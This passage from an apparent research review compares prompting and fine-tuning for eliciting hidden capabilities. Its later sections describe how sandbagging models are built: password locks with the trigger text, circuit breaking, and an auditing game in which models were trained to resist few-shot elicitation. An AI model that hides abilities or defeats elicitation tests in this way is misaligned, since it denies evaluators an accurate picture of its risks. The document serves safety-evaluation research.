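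On a larger model and harder tasks, 16 examples were not enough for fine-tuning to match prompting. Skianis and Likas gave Qwen2.5-7B seven tasks, such as converting Roman numerals, counting the letters in a word and translating into Pig Latin. Prompting averaged 84.6 per cent and LoRA 76.9. The gap again varied by task, with prompting ahead by 33 points on counting letters and LoRA ahead by 9 on naming a word's last letter. Each figure comes from a single set of 16 examples, so a different set could have changed it by several points.

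Skianis and Likas's main experiment shows another way in which someone with a model's weights could exceed the scores from both prompting and LoRA. They had a frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, inspect the Qwen model and rewrite its weights without gradient descent. On the last-letter task, the edited model scored 99.3 per cent, compared with 68.5 for prompting and 77.5 for LoRA. The editor recognised the rule and built it into the weights using the spelling of the words in the model's vocabulary, so it drew on far more than the 16 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning can also benefit from a stronger model's knowledge. When they added example pairs that the editing models had written for their own use, LoRA's average on the half-billion-weight model rose from 87.9 to 90.7 per cent. An attacker who starts with only a few demonstrations might still train on many more.

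### Flat curves and steady ones

On some tasks, performance barely improves even when the number of demonstrations increases greatly. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MachineLearningLM*, tested models on tables of data from finance, biology, healthcare and other fields. Each row described one case by a series of values, and the model had to predict its category. They removed the column names so that the models had to learn the pattern from the demonstrations rather than rely on prior knowledge of the subject. As the number of demonstrations rose from 8 to 512, the score of OpenAI's o3-mini rose only from 57.0 to 58.8 per cent, and was slightly lower at 512 than at 64. GPT-5-mini's score rose from 57.8 to 62.5 per cent.

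The extra examples did contain useful information. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, improved from 59.1 to 77.7 per cent on the same numbers of examples. Both language models therefore missed most of the available gain. Dong and colleagues did not fine-tune any language model on the test tasks, so their results can't show how much of this gain fine-tuning would have recovered. But they do show that a model's performance can stay flat as examples are added, even when those examples contain more for it to learn.

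Before fine-tuning, an evaluator can run a cheap check by fitting a conventional method to the same examples. If that method keeps improving as examples are added while the prompted model does not, the examples contain information that the prompted model is not using, and a fine-tuning run is worth its cost. The check works on tabular data, where random forests perform well. It would be of little use for tasks such as planning an experiment or writing software, for which no simple statistical method exists.

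Gains tend to be steadier on tasks with long answers. In Agarwal and colleagues' translation tests, Gemini's scores rose almost continuously up to 997 sentence pairs, the most they had. To test whether a longer prompt alone helped, they also repeated the same 25 pairs to fill prompts of up to 1,000 pairs. The score barely moved, so the gain came from new sentences. Summarisation was less consistent. With demonstrations from one collection of news articles, Gemini's summaries of other articles in that collection got worse after 50 demonstrations, and it sometimes invented dates and times. Its summaries of articles from a second collection kept improving.

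Agarwal and colleagues also looked for a smoother signal than accuracy by measuring the probability the model assigned to reference solutions for mathematics and science problems. This probability did not decline when accuracy began to fall after about 125 demonstrations, so an evaluator could not have used it to predict the fall.

Instruction following is a task with long answers on which the shot curve flattens early. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried to turn base models, which are pretrained but not trained further as assistants, into assistants by putting example conversations in the prompt. They scored the replies on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 marks a model's answers to a question and a follow-up. More demonstrations helped at first if they were of high quality, but the scores levelled off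 after 10 to 30, still below those of the assistants that the developers had made by fine-tuning the same base models.

Zhao and colleagues also gave both methods the same examples, in sets of 3 to 4,000. With high-quality data, the two methods' scores for the first answer were almost identical. On the follow-up question, fine-tuning was clearly better, and the prompted model did worse than the base model with no demonstrations. The researchers suggest that the prompted model had copied the style of the demonstrations too closely. This was partly because most of the demonstrations showed only a single question and answer. When the researchers added a follow-up to the three standard demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B's score on the follow-up question rose from 5.31 to 6.44 out of 10. A prompted test can therefore look adequate on the task the demonstrations show but fall short when the task goes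 a step further.

Their scores for nine base models test the ranking standard harder than the three Gemma sizes do. On the average of both marks, Llama-2-70B came second of the nine with three demonstrations in the prompt, but its fine-tuned version came seventh. The base version of GPT-4 came fourth with demonstrations, and fine-tuned GPT-4 came first. The rank correlation between the two lists, which would be 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, is only 0.25. On the first answer alone it is about 0.6. The developers fine-tuned these models in different ways and on far more than three examples, so the two methods did not have equal data. The comparison is closer to the situation of an evaluator who has a short prompt and must guess what a well-equipped team could do with the weights.

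### What moves the crossover point

The length of the answers affects how much a model can learn from each example. In the gardening task, an answer is a choice among five causes and carries at most 2.3 bits of information. A translated sentence carries much more, including vocabulary, word order and grammar that may help with the next sentence. Each further pair in the prompt can therefore add something new, which keeps the shot curve rising and may postpone the crossover. But long answers also provide more training data for fine-tuning. Each example in the odd-or-even task contains 20 labels, so 100 examples provide 2,000, which may be one reason the model learned the rule so quickly through fine-tuning. Length is not the only factor, as the early plateau in instruction following shows. A few conversations may be enough to convey the style the evaluator wants, and later ones mostly repeat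 it.

Model size has no consistent effect on where the curves cross. On BIG-Bench Hard, prompting's advantage at 30 examples shrank as the Gemma models got larger, which suggests an earlier crossover. With 150 examples, fine-tuning led prompting by 13.1 points on both the 2B and 9B models, but by only 8.4 on the 27B model. The Qwen results suggest a later crossover in a larger model, since LoRA trailed prompting by 1.4 points at half a billion weights and by 7.7 at seven billion. But the tasks changed too, and harder tasks could explain the difference. Neither trend can be assumed to hold for current frontier models without testing, since the largest Gemma model has 27 billion weights and the version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Agarwal and colleagues used dates from February 2024.

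Models also differ in how well they use a long prompt, and this can matter more than the number of demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations of the odd-or-even task, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved about 20 per cent of sequences, ten times the share that the 27B Gemma model solved with 300. The models also differed when researchers swapped the labels in a task, so that the correct answers contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining. Gemma performed badly when given demonstrations of a yes-or-no task with every answer reversed, and did much better after fine-tuning. Gemini came close to its normal accuracy on a reversed sentiment task when given up to 2,048 demonstrations.

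Training can improve a model's ability to learn from demonstrations in its prompt. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on tables rose from 51.8 to 60.1 per cent as the number of demonstrations increased from 8 to 512. Dong and colleagues trained the model with LoRA on about three million artificial prediction tasks, none of which came from the test datasets. The trained model's accuracy rose from 58.4 to 75.3 per cent over the same range, within about two and a half points of the random forest. The level at which accuracy stops rising with more demonstrations therefore depends partly on the model, and someone with the weights can change it. A developer who improves a model's use of long prompts may also see its prompted scores jump, even though the model might have gained the same abilities from fine-tuning before the change.

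Fine-tuning scores depend on how carefully the settings are chosen. When Bornschein and colleagues chose settings separately for each task, the 9B model scored 69.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning on 150 examples. When they used one combination for all 23 tasks, it scored 60.2, even though they had picked the combination with the best average on the test questions. Fine-tuning's lead over prompting fell from 13.1 points to 3.6. Much of the drop was related to the order of training. With a conventional procedure that drew examples from the whole set, a single combination of settings reached 68.1. A careless team could easily have run only the version that scored 60.2 and reported that prompting was nearly as good as fine-tuning.

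This means a fair comparison takes many training runs. The Qwen-3 check alone took 2,400 for three small models and five tasks. Long prompts also take time to process. Agarwal and colleagues found that, with large numbers of demonstrations, doubling the number nearly doubled the time per answer, even when the system stored its earlier calculations. An evaluator who can do only a few training runs can still use the combined method instead of relying on the prompt alone. With 30 examples and the same settings for all the tasks, this method brought the 9B Gemma model to 69.1 per cent, which was 12 points better than the best prompt and 16 better than ordinary fine-tuning with settings tuned for each task.

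## Experiments on what each method generalises

Prompting and fine-tuning a model for a task can produce the same score on that task but different abilities on others. An evaluation covers only a sample of the tasks that matter, so the evaluator also needs to know how the model will do on questions that use the same material in a new way. Fine-tuned models do at least as well as prompted ones on some of these questions. But when a question requires a newly learned fact in a different form from the training text, a fine-tuned model may fail almost every time, while the same model with the fact in its prompt is almost always right.

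### Tests outside the training distribution

Fine-tuning once had a reputation for teaching shortcuts, based on studies that often compared models of very different sizes. Fine-tuned models did well on questions from the same source as their training examples (in distribution) and badly on questions from elsewhere (out of distribution), while prompted models seemed more robust. One study compared a prompted GPT-3 with a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model 500 times smaller.

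*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on the same seven OPT models from Meta, which have 125 million to 30 billion weights, and gave each method 16 examples. In one task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. A model can often guess correctly by checking whether the sentences share words, so the out-of-distribution test used pairs on which this shortcut is unreliable. For example, "The gardener was thanked by the editor" does not imply "The gardener thanked the editor", although the words are nearly the same.

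When the models compared were the same size, most of fine-tuning's supposed weakness disappeared. On the out-of-distribution test, with examples from the RTE dataset, fine-tuning beat prompting by 12 points for the 6.7B model and 11 for the 13B model, but trailed by 2 for the 30B model. With examples from the MNLI dataset, it led by 9 points at 6.7B and 8 at 13B, and tied at 30B. Comparing models of different sizes could have created the earlier impression, since with RTE examples the prompted 30B model scored 11 points higher than the fine-tuned 125M model.

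Fine-tuning did better in this experiment partly because the OPT models used their prompts poorly. When prompted with MNLI examples, most did little better out of distribution than a model that always gives the same answer. Mosbach and colleagues repeated the RTE test with five models from the Pythia family, and fine-tuning matched prompting at one size and beat it by 2 to 8 points at the others. Current models use prompts far better than either family, so the study is stronger evidence that fine-tuning can generalise than that it generalises better than prompting.

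Fine-tuning results also depend on which checkpoint researchers keep. Out-of-distribution accuracy can vary widely between checkpoints from the same training run, even when accuracy on the training task is steady. With the 13B model, 50 out-of-distribution questions were enough to distinguish the checkpoints that generalised well from those that didn't. An attacker who knows the eventual task could choose a checkpoint this way, but an evaluator who chooses by accuracy on the training task may keep a worse one and underestimate the risk.

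### Learning an invented grammar

When fine-tuning and in-context learning are compared on ordinary language tasks, the model may have seen the test questions during pretraining, and it is hard to say how much one set of texts differs from another. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, avoided both problems by inventing languages whose sentences are meaningless strings of symbols. A grammar generates each string by repeatedly replacing symbols. For example, one symbol turns into either "3 1" or "1 2 3" with equal probability, and other rules determine where that symbol can appear. The model sees only the finished strings and has to learn the pattern from them.

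The researchers tested 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. They used the same strings for fine-tuning and prompting, in sets that doubled in size from one string to as many as 1,024, though prompts were limited by each model's context window. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to new valid strings and to invalid strings that were a single edit away from a valid one. They scored models by AUC, the chance that the model assigns a higher probability to a random valid string than to a random invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

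In distribution, fine-tuning scored higher than prompting for most models, and the gap grew with the number of example strings. Every model eventually exceeded 0.99 after fine-tuning, typically with about 512 strings. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. A few models, including Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, did nearly as well with prompting as with fine-tuning on the same number of strings.

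Prompting did better at ranking the models. If Llama-2 and Llama-3 count as separate families, the seven families' prompted scores have a rank correlation of about 0.86 with their average fine-tuned scores. But the fine-tuned averages all lie between 0.88 and 0.93, so the ranking is a poor guide to how far apart the models are, and with enough training the differences nearly vanish. A low prompted score mostly meant that a model was poor at learning from its prompt.

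For the out-of-distribution test, Ghosh and colleagues changed the grammar one rule at a time, first replacing "1 2 3" with "1 3 2", until they had five increasingly distant languages. The models still saw examples only from the original. Fine-tuning's advantage disappeared, and both methods did well only on the nearest language. This result is not very surprising, because strings from the original language contain no information about the new rules. A model that had learned the original perfectly would have good reason to treat "1 3 2" as an error. Ghosh and colleagues also ran a similar comparison on MNLI, where the relation between the sentences stays the same and only the type of text changes. There, fine-tuning did better both in and out of distribution.

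A further test compared the two methods' losses on individual strings to see whether the same strings were easy or difficult for both. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples rose. The methods were most alike when both had learned only part of the language, and they improved in different ways from there.

The difference was clearer when the researchers kept the grammar but replaced the digits with tokens that are rare in pretraining data. Prompted scores for Qwen-2.5-7B fell to their lowest level, while fine-tuning was much less affected. A hazardous task written in unusual notation might therefore look harder in a prompted test than it would be for a fine-tuned model, but nobody has tested this.

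### Facts that work in only one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts that no model could have seen in pretraining, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". Thirty facts were written with the name first and another 30 with the description first, each with 30 paraphrases that kept the original order. The researchers then asked about the facts in both directions, for example who Barrington is and who directed the film.

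For comparison, they left GPT-3's weights unchanged, put a fact in the prompt and asked for it in reverse, after three demonstrations of how to do this. The results for the largest GPT-3 model, in per cent correct, were:

| Order in which the model saw the fact | Fine-tuned, same order | Fine-tuned, reversed | Fact in the prompt, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
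| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 | 100 |

The fine-tuned model had learned the descriptions that came before names almost perfectly, but it could hardly ever produce the description from the name. The failure also appeared in the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. When the researchers trained it on facts with the name first and then gave it the description, the right name was no more probable than a random name from the training data. Larger models, other training settings and a dataset of 40,000 documents did not help.

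Berglund and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Training on "A is B" uses gradient descent to make the model more likely to predict B after A. The update may therefore add information about B to the model's representation of A, but nothing in the loss requires the model to predict A after B. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can attend to both names at once and doesn't need a stored link between them.

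The prompted test in this comparison was very easy, because the relevant fact came right before the question. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) made it harder by putting the whole training set in the prompt, so the model had to find the fact among thousands of sentences. Gemini 1.5 Flash still scored close to 100 per cent on the reversals. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, it scored close to zero, although it only had to choose among four names and guessing would score 25 per cent. It did worse than chance because it preferred names that training had taught it to produce, whatever the question was.

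A different training procedure can partly fix the problem. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that models still scored near zero on reversed facts after ordinary fine-tuning, even when other facts in the training data appeared in both orders. Training Gemma-3 4B to reconstruct sentences from copies with some words hidden raised its accuracy to 45.0 per cent on the invented celebrities and 16.7 per cent on a set of nonsense words. But accuracy fell back to zero if the procedure never hid the name that came first in a sentence, so that the model never had to predict it. The model's internal states suggested that it had stored the two directions of a fact as separate entries.

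### Deductions from facts the model has just met

After testing reversal, the simplest inference a model can draw from a new fact, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash could combine facts. They again compared putting the training documents in the prompt with fine-tuning on them. They used nonsense words so that the model could not know the answers from pretraining, and confirmed on their simpler datasets that a model that had not seen the documents did no better than guessing.

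One dataset had 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples with different introductions. The test asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Prompting beat fine-tuning, but by less than on the celebrity task. The researchers suspected that nonsense words make a long prompt harder to use. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the prompted score on the celebrity task fell substantially.

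A second dataset had 69 small logic problems. In one, the model learns that all glon are yomp and that all troff are glon, and must conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, but prompting scored much higher. Fine-tuning may have beaten chance because word associations alone are enough for some forms of the argument. When a form uses "some" in place of "all", the associations are the same but the conclusion no longer follows.

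The largest dataset was closer to real knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words. They then wrote 2,200 short articles about the categories. The prompt held only about an eighth of the articles, because many facts were repeated and very long prompts made the model less accurate. Prompting did moderately better than fine-tuning on average, even on questions that only rephrased a trained fact, and its lead was larger on reversals and deductions. Prompting helped very little when the articles stated only a category's parent category and the test asked for everything that followed from it.

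Fine-tuning scored above chance on reversals in this dataset, unlike with the celebrities, probably because related facts gave the model another way to reach the answer. For example, one article may mention birds and eagles in only one order, but if others say that eagles have wings, the model can use those associations to link eagles to birds. Textbooks and collections of research papers repeat their main facts in many orders and contexts, so the near-zero scores on isolated facts probably overstate how badly fine-tuning on such material would generalise.

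#### Adding the inferences to the training data

Lampinen and colleagues also used the prompted model to improve the fine-tuned one. They asked it to rephrase and reverse individual sentences, so that "femp are more dangerous than glon" could yield "glon are less dangerous than femp". They then put the full training set in the prompt and asked the model what followed from one document combined with the rest. Finally, they fine-tuned on the original data plus these inferences.

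On the celebrity reversals, this raised the fine-tuned score from near zero to about the level of prompting. On the other datasets of invented facts, it also beat ordinary fine-tuning and, in many cases, prompting. The method needed no outside facts because the conclusions were already implicit in the documents. Ordinary fine-tuning had failed to make them available at test time, and using extra computation to write them out put them in a form the model could learn.

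If a model fine-tuned on a set of documents can't combine them, that doesn't show that training on those documents is harmless. A second run with the inferences written out in the training data might give a very different result. The prompted test can warn of this, because a model that can draw a conclusion with the documents in its context can usually also write that conclusion down as training data.

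The advantage of prompting depends on the model and on the kind of learning. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting scored below ordinary fine-tuning on some tests, including the deductions from the invented categories. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also taught Gemini an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. Prompting was generally better with few examples, but its score hardly changed as the number rose, while fine-tuning kept improving. New combinations of the rules were about as easy as familiar ones, with no collapse like the one on reversed facts. Much of what an attacker might want from a model is procedural, and for such skills this small experiment may be a better guide than the celebrity tests.

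### Knowledge in the prompt and knowledge in the weights

Ghosh and colleagues compare in-context learning to an open-book exam and fine-tuning to a closed-book one. When the prompt contains the facts needed for an answer, the score measures how well the model reads and reasons. If the model is instead fine-tuned on those facts and tested without them in the prompt, the score measures what it stored and whether it can recall that when given the question.

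Suppose the gardening magazine learns of a new fungus, ring rust, that leaves orange circles on rose leaves. If the prompt includes a sentence about ring rust, the model can match it to a letter that mentions orange circles. If the model is instead fine-tuned only on sentences that give the name before the symptoms, it may be able to describe ring rust when asked about it by name but still fail to identify it from a letter. Training on letters paired with diagnoses would teach the model to go from symptoms to name, as the magazine needs. The same information can therefore produce a high or low fine-tuned score, depending on how the training examples are written.

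This is another way the lower-bound standard can fail, as it did on the reversed celebrities. If potential attackers already have the relevant documents, the open-book score still matters, because they can paste the documents into a prompt. If they don't, the evaluator needs to know what is in the weights, and a prompt that supplies the facts will make the model look more knowledgeable than it is, as the French–English dictionary would in Greenblatt and colleagues' example.

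Chlon and Huang's control uses demonstrations with the right form but no relevant content, which helps to separate the two cases. The score with the control is the better estimate of what the model already knew, but neither it nor the score with relevant demonstrations measures how much the model could store through training.

The distinction is especially important for models whose developers try to keep hazardous knowledge out of the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) claims that removing selected text from the pretraining data builds tamper-resistant safeguards into models with published weights. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if people who have the weights cannot easily undo it, for example by training the model further on the removed text.

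Prompted tests are a poor way to check such a claim. If a developer had filtered a branch of biology out of the training data, demonstrations that only showed the answer format would have little knowledge to elicit, and the score could stay low. That low score would not show how many documents an attacker would need to teach the model the missing material. Adding the missing facts to the prompt might raise the score immediately, since a model can use facts in its prompt that it did not learn in training. But this high score would not show that the safeguard fails under training. To find that out, someone has to train the model on increasing amounts of the missing material and measure what it retains.

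### Facts that change a model's persona

Demonstrations can also change how a model presents itself. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on harmless facts about a historical figure, written as first-person answers, can lead a model to adopt that figure's identity and views on unrelated subjects. Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested whether a prompt could do the same, in preliminary work for the winter 2026 session of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. They used biographical details about Adolf Hitler, such as his birthplace and taste in music, none of which expressed a political opinion.

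They put varying numbers of these facts in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B and asked five questions about its identity, such as its name and year of birth, 20 times each. The share of answers that matched Hitler rose along an S-shaped curve and passed 50 per cent at about six facts. Another language model scored how well the answers to five unrelated questions about values and wishes agreed with Llama's intended values. This score fell from about 92 to about 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell less, from about 91 to 74.

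The researchers explain the curve with a version of the Bayesian account of in-context learning, in which the model is inferring who is speaking. They propose that evidence from training and from the prompt adds up on one scale:

log-odds of the persona = starting value + effect of fine-tuning + effect of the prompt.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the persona's probability and the probability of everything else. Suppose, for simplicity, that they start at −6 and each fact adds 1. The persona's probability would be about 5 per cent after three facts, 50 per cent after six and about 95 per cent after nine. An evaluator who stopped at three facts would see a nearly flat shot curve, just before it rises steeply.

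Berczi and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning in GPT-4.1. With facts in its prompt, the model's answers matched Hitler up to about 90 per cent of the time. When it was fine-tuned on 90 facts, they matched 71 per cent of the time after two passes through the data and 99 per cent after five. Filling the fine-tuned model's prompt with ordinary answers from an AI assistant reversed 68 per cent of the fall in the alignment score after two passes, but only 14 per cent after five. The researchers' explanation is that the longer training had shifted the log-odds further than the prompt could shift them back.

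The methods did not match on every dataset. Up to 90 in-context examples from the earlier fine-tuning research, about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names, produced essentially no change of persona. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt works only when its facts point to a character already familiar from pretraining. A developer who used prompts to screen customers' training files for persona changes could therefore miss some.

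These experiments measure behaviour, whereas dangerous-capability tests measure ability. Llama could presumably have imitated Hitler on request before it saw any of the facts, and the facts changed which character it adopted by default. Similarly, a fall in the alignment score shows that the model gave worse answers to questions about its values. Berczi and colleagues did not test whether it became better or worse at biology or programming.

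## Tests on models with deliberately hidden abilities

The experiments described so far had no independent measure of what a model could do. When demonstrations took the 9B Gemma model to 57 per cent and fine-tuning took it to 70, nobody knew whether a better method would have reached 85. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding an ability in a model themselves. They know how well the model performs with the ability switched on, so they can measure how much of it each method recovers.

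Suppose a model diagnoses 80 of the gardening magazine's 100 letters correctly with its ability switched on, and 30 with the ability hidden. If ten demonstrations in the prompt raise the score from 30 to 45, they have recovered 15 of the 50 missing points, or 30 per cent. In general,

share recovered = (score after elicitation − hidden score) / (full score − hidden score).

The share can exceed 100 per cent because fine-tuning may also teach the model something new. The full score is therefore a known minimum that a good elicitation method should reach, and an attacker might score higher.

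### How researchers hide an ability

The simplest way to make a model hide an ability is to prompt it with an instruction to give wrong answers, or a reason to give them, without changing its weights.

A password-locked model has the underperformance in its weights. Greenblatt and colleagues, who introduced these models, start with a strong model and a much weaker one. For each problem x and a fixed password w, the training data contain two examples:

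- x, followed by an answer in the style of the weak model
- w + x + w, followed by an answer in the style of the strong model.

After enough training, the strong model gives weak answers unless it sees the password. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" To keep the model from treating any odd sentence as the password, 80 per cent of the examples with weak answers included a wrong password, such as a remark about fishing for tuna. The password contains no information about the task, so the model has the ability, in the paper's sense, even when it does not show it.

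Circuit breaking adds another stage of training to a password-locked model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes this stage as training the middle layers to shift the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, away from their previous values whenever the password is missing. Researchers expected this to make the ability harder to recover, because the model then differs internally as well as in its answers.

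### Fine-tuning on a single demonstration

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four realistic tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining bugs in programs, and answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects. They then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password.

On the three tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Training on one demonstration repeated it between 256 and 1,024 times. The researchers picked the number of passes that gave the best test results, so an evaluator without a large test set might do slightly worse.

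MMLU needed a few hundred examples, and Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because the letter of a multiple-choice option is less informative and easier to memorise than a long answer. A worked program shows the model competent work at every token, whereas someone could arrive at the answer "C" in many ways, including by guessing.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed far below their full scores, regardless of the number of answers. On the faulty programs, even good reference explanations left a large gap, probably because the full ability had come from reinforcement learning and the model could not imitate the references well. Training on the strong model's own explanations closed the gap. An evaluator who has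 only mediocre demonstrations of a dangerous task may therefore underestimate the model's ability even after fine-tuning it.

Reinforcement learning could recover hidden abilities without any good demonstrations, as long as the locked model sometimes succeeded by chance. It recovered most of the coding ability. It did worse on mathematics when the model had learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which solves so few problems that there were almost no correct answers to reward.

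These models might be easy to unlock because fine-tuning had hidden their abilities only superficially. To check, the researchers trained tiny transformers, with 18 million weights, to apply a sequence of simple functions to four numbers. They trained some on the locked data from the start and locked others only after they had learned the task. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent, though the amount was still small.

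These results don't establish how well demonstrations in a prompt would have worked. Greenblatt and colleagues say that few-shot prompting was sometimes not enough on MMLU. But they had trained the MMLU model on prompts that already contained a correctly answered question, so it had learned to answer badly despite a correct demonstration, and a prompt's failure on that model could come from this training. They made no special effort to make their models resist clever prompts, and describe them as "a poor fit" for evaluating prompting methods. If a prompt succeeded on the other models, the lock might have been weak. Some locks do seem to have been weak, since even fine-tuning on the weak model's answers slightly improved accuracy on two of the four tasks.

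### An audit of five unknown models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest set up by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. A red team hid models' abilities, and a blue team looked for them. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which were underperforming, and on which tests, without knowing how they were made.

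Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. The red team had trained both from Llama-3.3-70B to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Cedar did so on almost everything unless its prompt began with three meaningless symbols. Oak did so only on hacking exercises in which the model uses software tools to find a hidden string of text. It performed normally on these if the tool descriptions were indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

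The other three models were honest, but the red team had made them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched to Greek, Chinese or Arabic in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was Llama-3.1-8B with 300 extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model with strangely poor results.

#### Prompting

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It relied mainly on prompts, including few-shot prompts and sixteen system prompts, and looked for unusually large improvements. Cedar improved less than Yew and less than an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B used for comparison. Some honest models improved after prompts that should have made no difference, and different models responded to different prompts. The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It judged all three honest models to be sandbagging and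 concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy.

Cedar resisted demonstrations because the red team had trained it to. Models trained with an earlier recipe scored much higher when given few-shot prompts. The red team therefore added prompts with two and five demonstrations to the training data, along with other variations, so that Cedar would imitate the weaker model on those prompts too. Few-shot prompting can evidently expose a hidden ability, unless someone expected an in-context test and trained the model to fail it.

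#### Training

In the second phase, the blue team could train the models on up to sixteen demonstrations of each test. It used only one, hoping that honest models would improve little from a single demonstration. The demonstration was a transcript of a Claude model solving a problem that was difficult for the model under test. The team trained on it repeatedly and kept the version that improved most.

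On every test where the team tried this, Cedar recovered its hidden ability and scored higher than it did with the password. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises. When the researchers did so after the contest, a single demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, compared with 13 for the password. Most of that gain therefore came from ability the red team had not hidden. The larger figure is more useful for predicting what an attacker could achieve, and testing with the password alone would not have shown it.

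Models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the comparison model gained 10 on part of BIG-Bench Hard. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves from the demonstration. These gains made it hard to tell which models had been sandbagging, and the blue team still classified only two of the five correctly. The gains are less of a problem when measuring capability, where the aim is to find out how far training can raise the score, whatever the reason.

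The demonstration usually had to come from the test being measured. Cedar was an exception because its underperformance was general, and training it on one science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points. Training Oak on BIG-Bench Hard improved its results there by 7 points but did nothing for the hacking exercises. Greenblatt and colleagues had found better transfer, even between mathematics and code, but their model was locked on both. An evaluator who fine-tunes on a harmless task to avoid hazardous data could miss an ability that the model hides only on the hazardous task.

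The blue team also tried anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to answer harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model's test scores improved and most got worse. Other settings tried after the contest did not help. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities this way, often with training questions much closer to the test. Open refusals and quietly poor answers may therefore need different treatment, and an evaluator cannot assume that removing refusals also removes sandbagging.

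### Five demonstrations in the prompt or four in training

The auditing game gave prompting and fine-tuning different material. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) ran both as baselines with more similar material. It put five correctly answered questions in the prompt, or fine-tuned on four. All the demonstrations came from MMLU, even when the test was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber hazards.

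The researchers told four models to sandbag and then tried to recover their scores. The table gives accuracy on WMDP in per cent. The fine-tuned figures are averages over five training runs, and the number after each ± is the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | Told to sandbag, no demonstrations | Five demonstrations in the prompt | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.8 | 19.9 | 54.1 ± 4.2 | 58.6 ± 7.5 |
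| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.5 | 22.4 | 57.9 ± 13.2 | not run |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.8 | 48.3 | 54.1 ± 3.1 | 57.3 ± 2.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.3 | 63.8 | 48.3 ± 8.4 | 54.8 ± 14.5 |

The best fine-tuned averages are within four points of one another, but the prompted scores span 44 points. A developer withholding any model that reached 50 per cent would have withheld only Qwen based on the prompted scores, but all four models based on the fine-tuned ones. The prompted scores also rank the models in exactly the opposite order from the best fine-tuned averages, so they are clearly no guide to the fine-tuned ranking. That ranking is itself unreliable, because the differences are smaller than most of the variation between runs. The pattern was the same on MMLU and a school science test, with fine-tuning ahead on three models and prompting ahead on Qwen.

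Random guessing among four options would score 25 per cent. Llama scored well below that when told to sandbag, which is hard to do without some idea of which answer to avoid. Oddly, Mistral's score on the school science test fell from 16.5 per cent to 6.4 when it saw five correct demonstrations, which seem to have made it better at choosing wrong answers. A score far below chance is itself a warning of sandbagging, but a model that imitates a weaker one, as Cedar did, would not show this sign.

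Niyigaba and colleagues also tested versions of a Mistral model that *The Elicitation Game* had locked or circuit-broken. They included another prompting baseline, response prefill, in which the evaluator writes the opening words of the model's answer so that it appears to have committed itself to answering correctly. Prefill uses no demonstrations. The results, again in per cent correct, were:

| Version of Mistral | Five demonstrations in the prompt | Prefill | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
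|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8 | 57.0 | 39.2 ± 11.9 | 28.2 ± 17.1 |
| Password-locked, instruction-tuned | 51.4 | 50.3 | 21.5 ± 11.0 | 17.8 ± 4.2 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8 | 60.8 | 55.2 ± 5.2 | 58.4 ± 2.3 |
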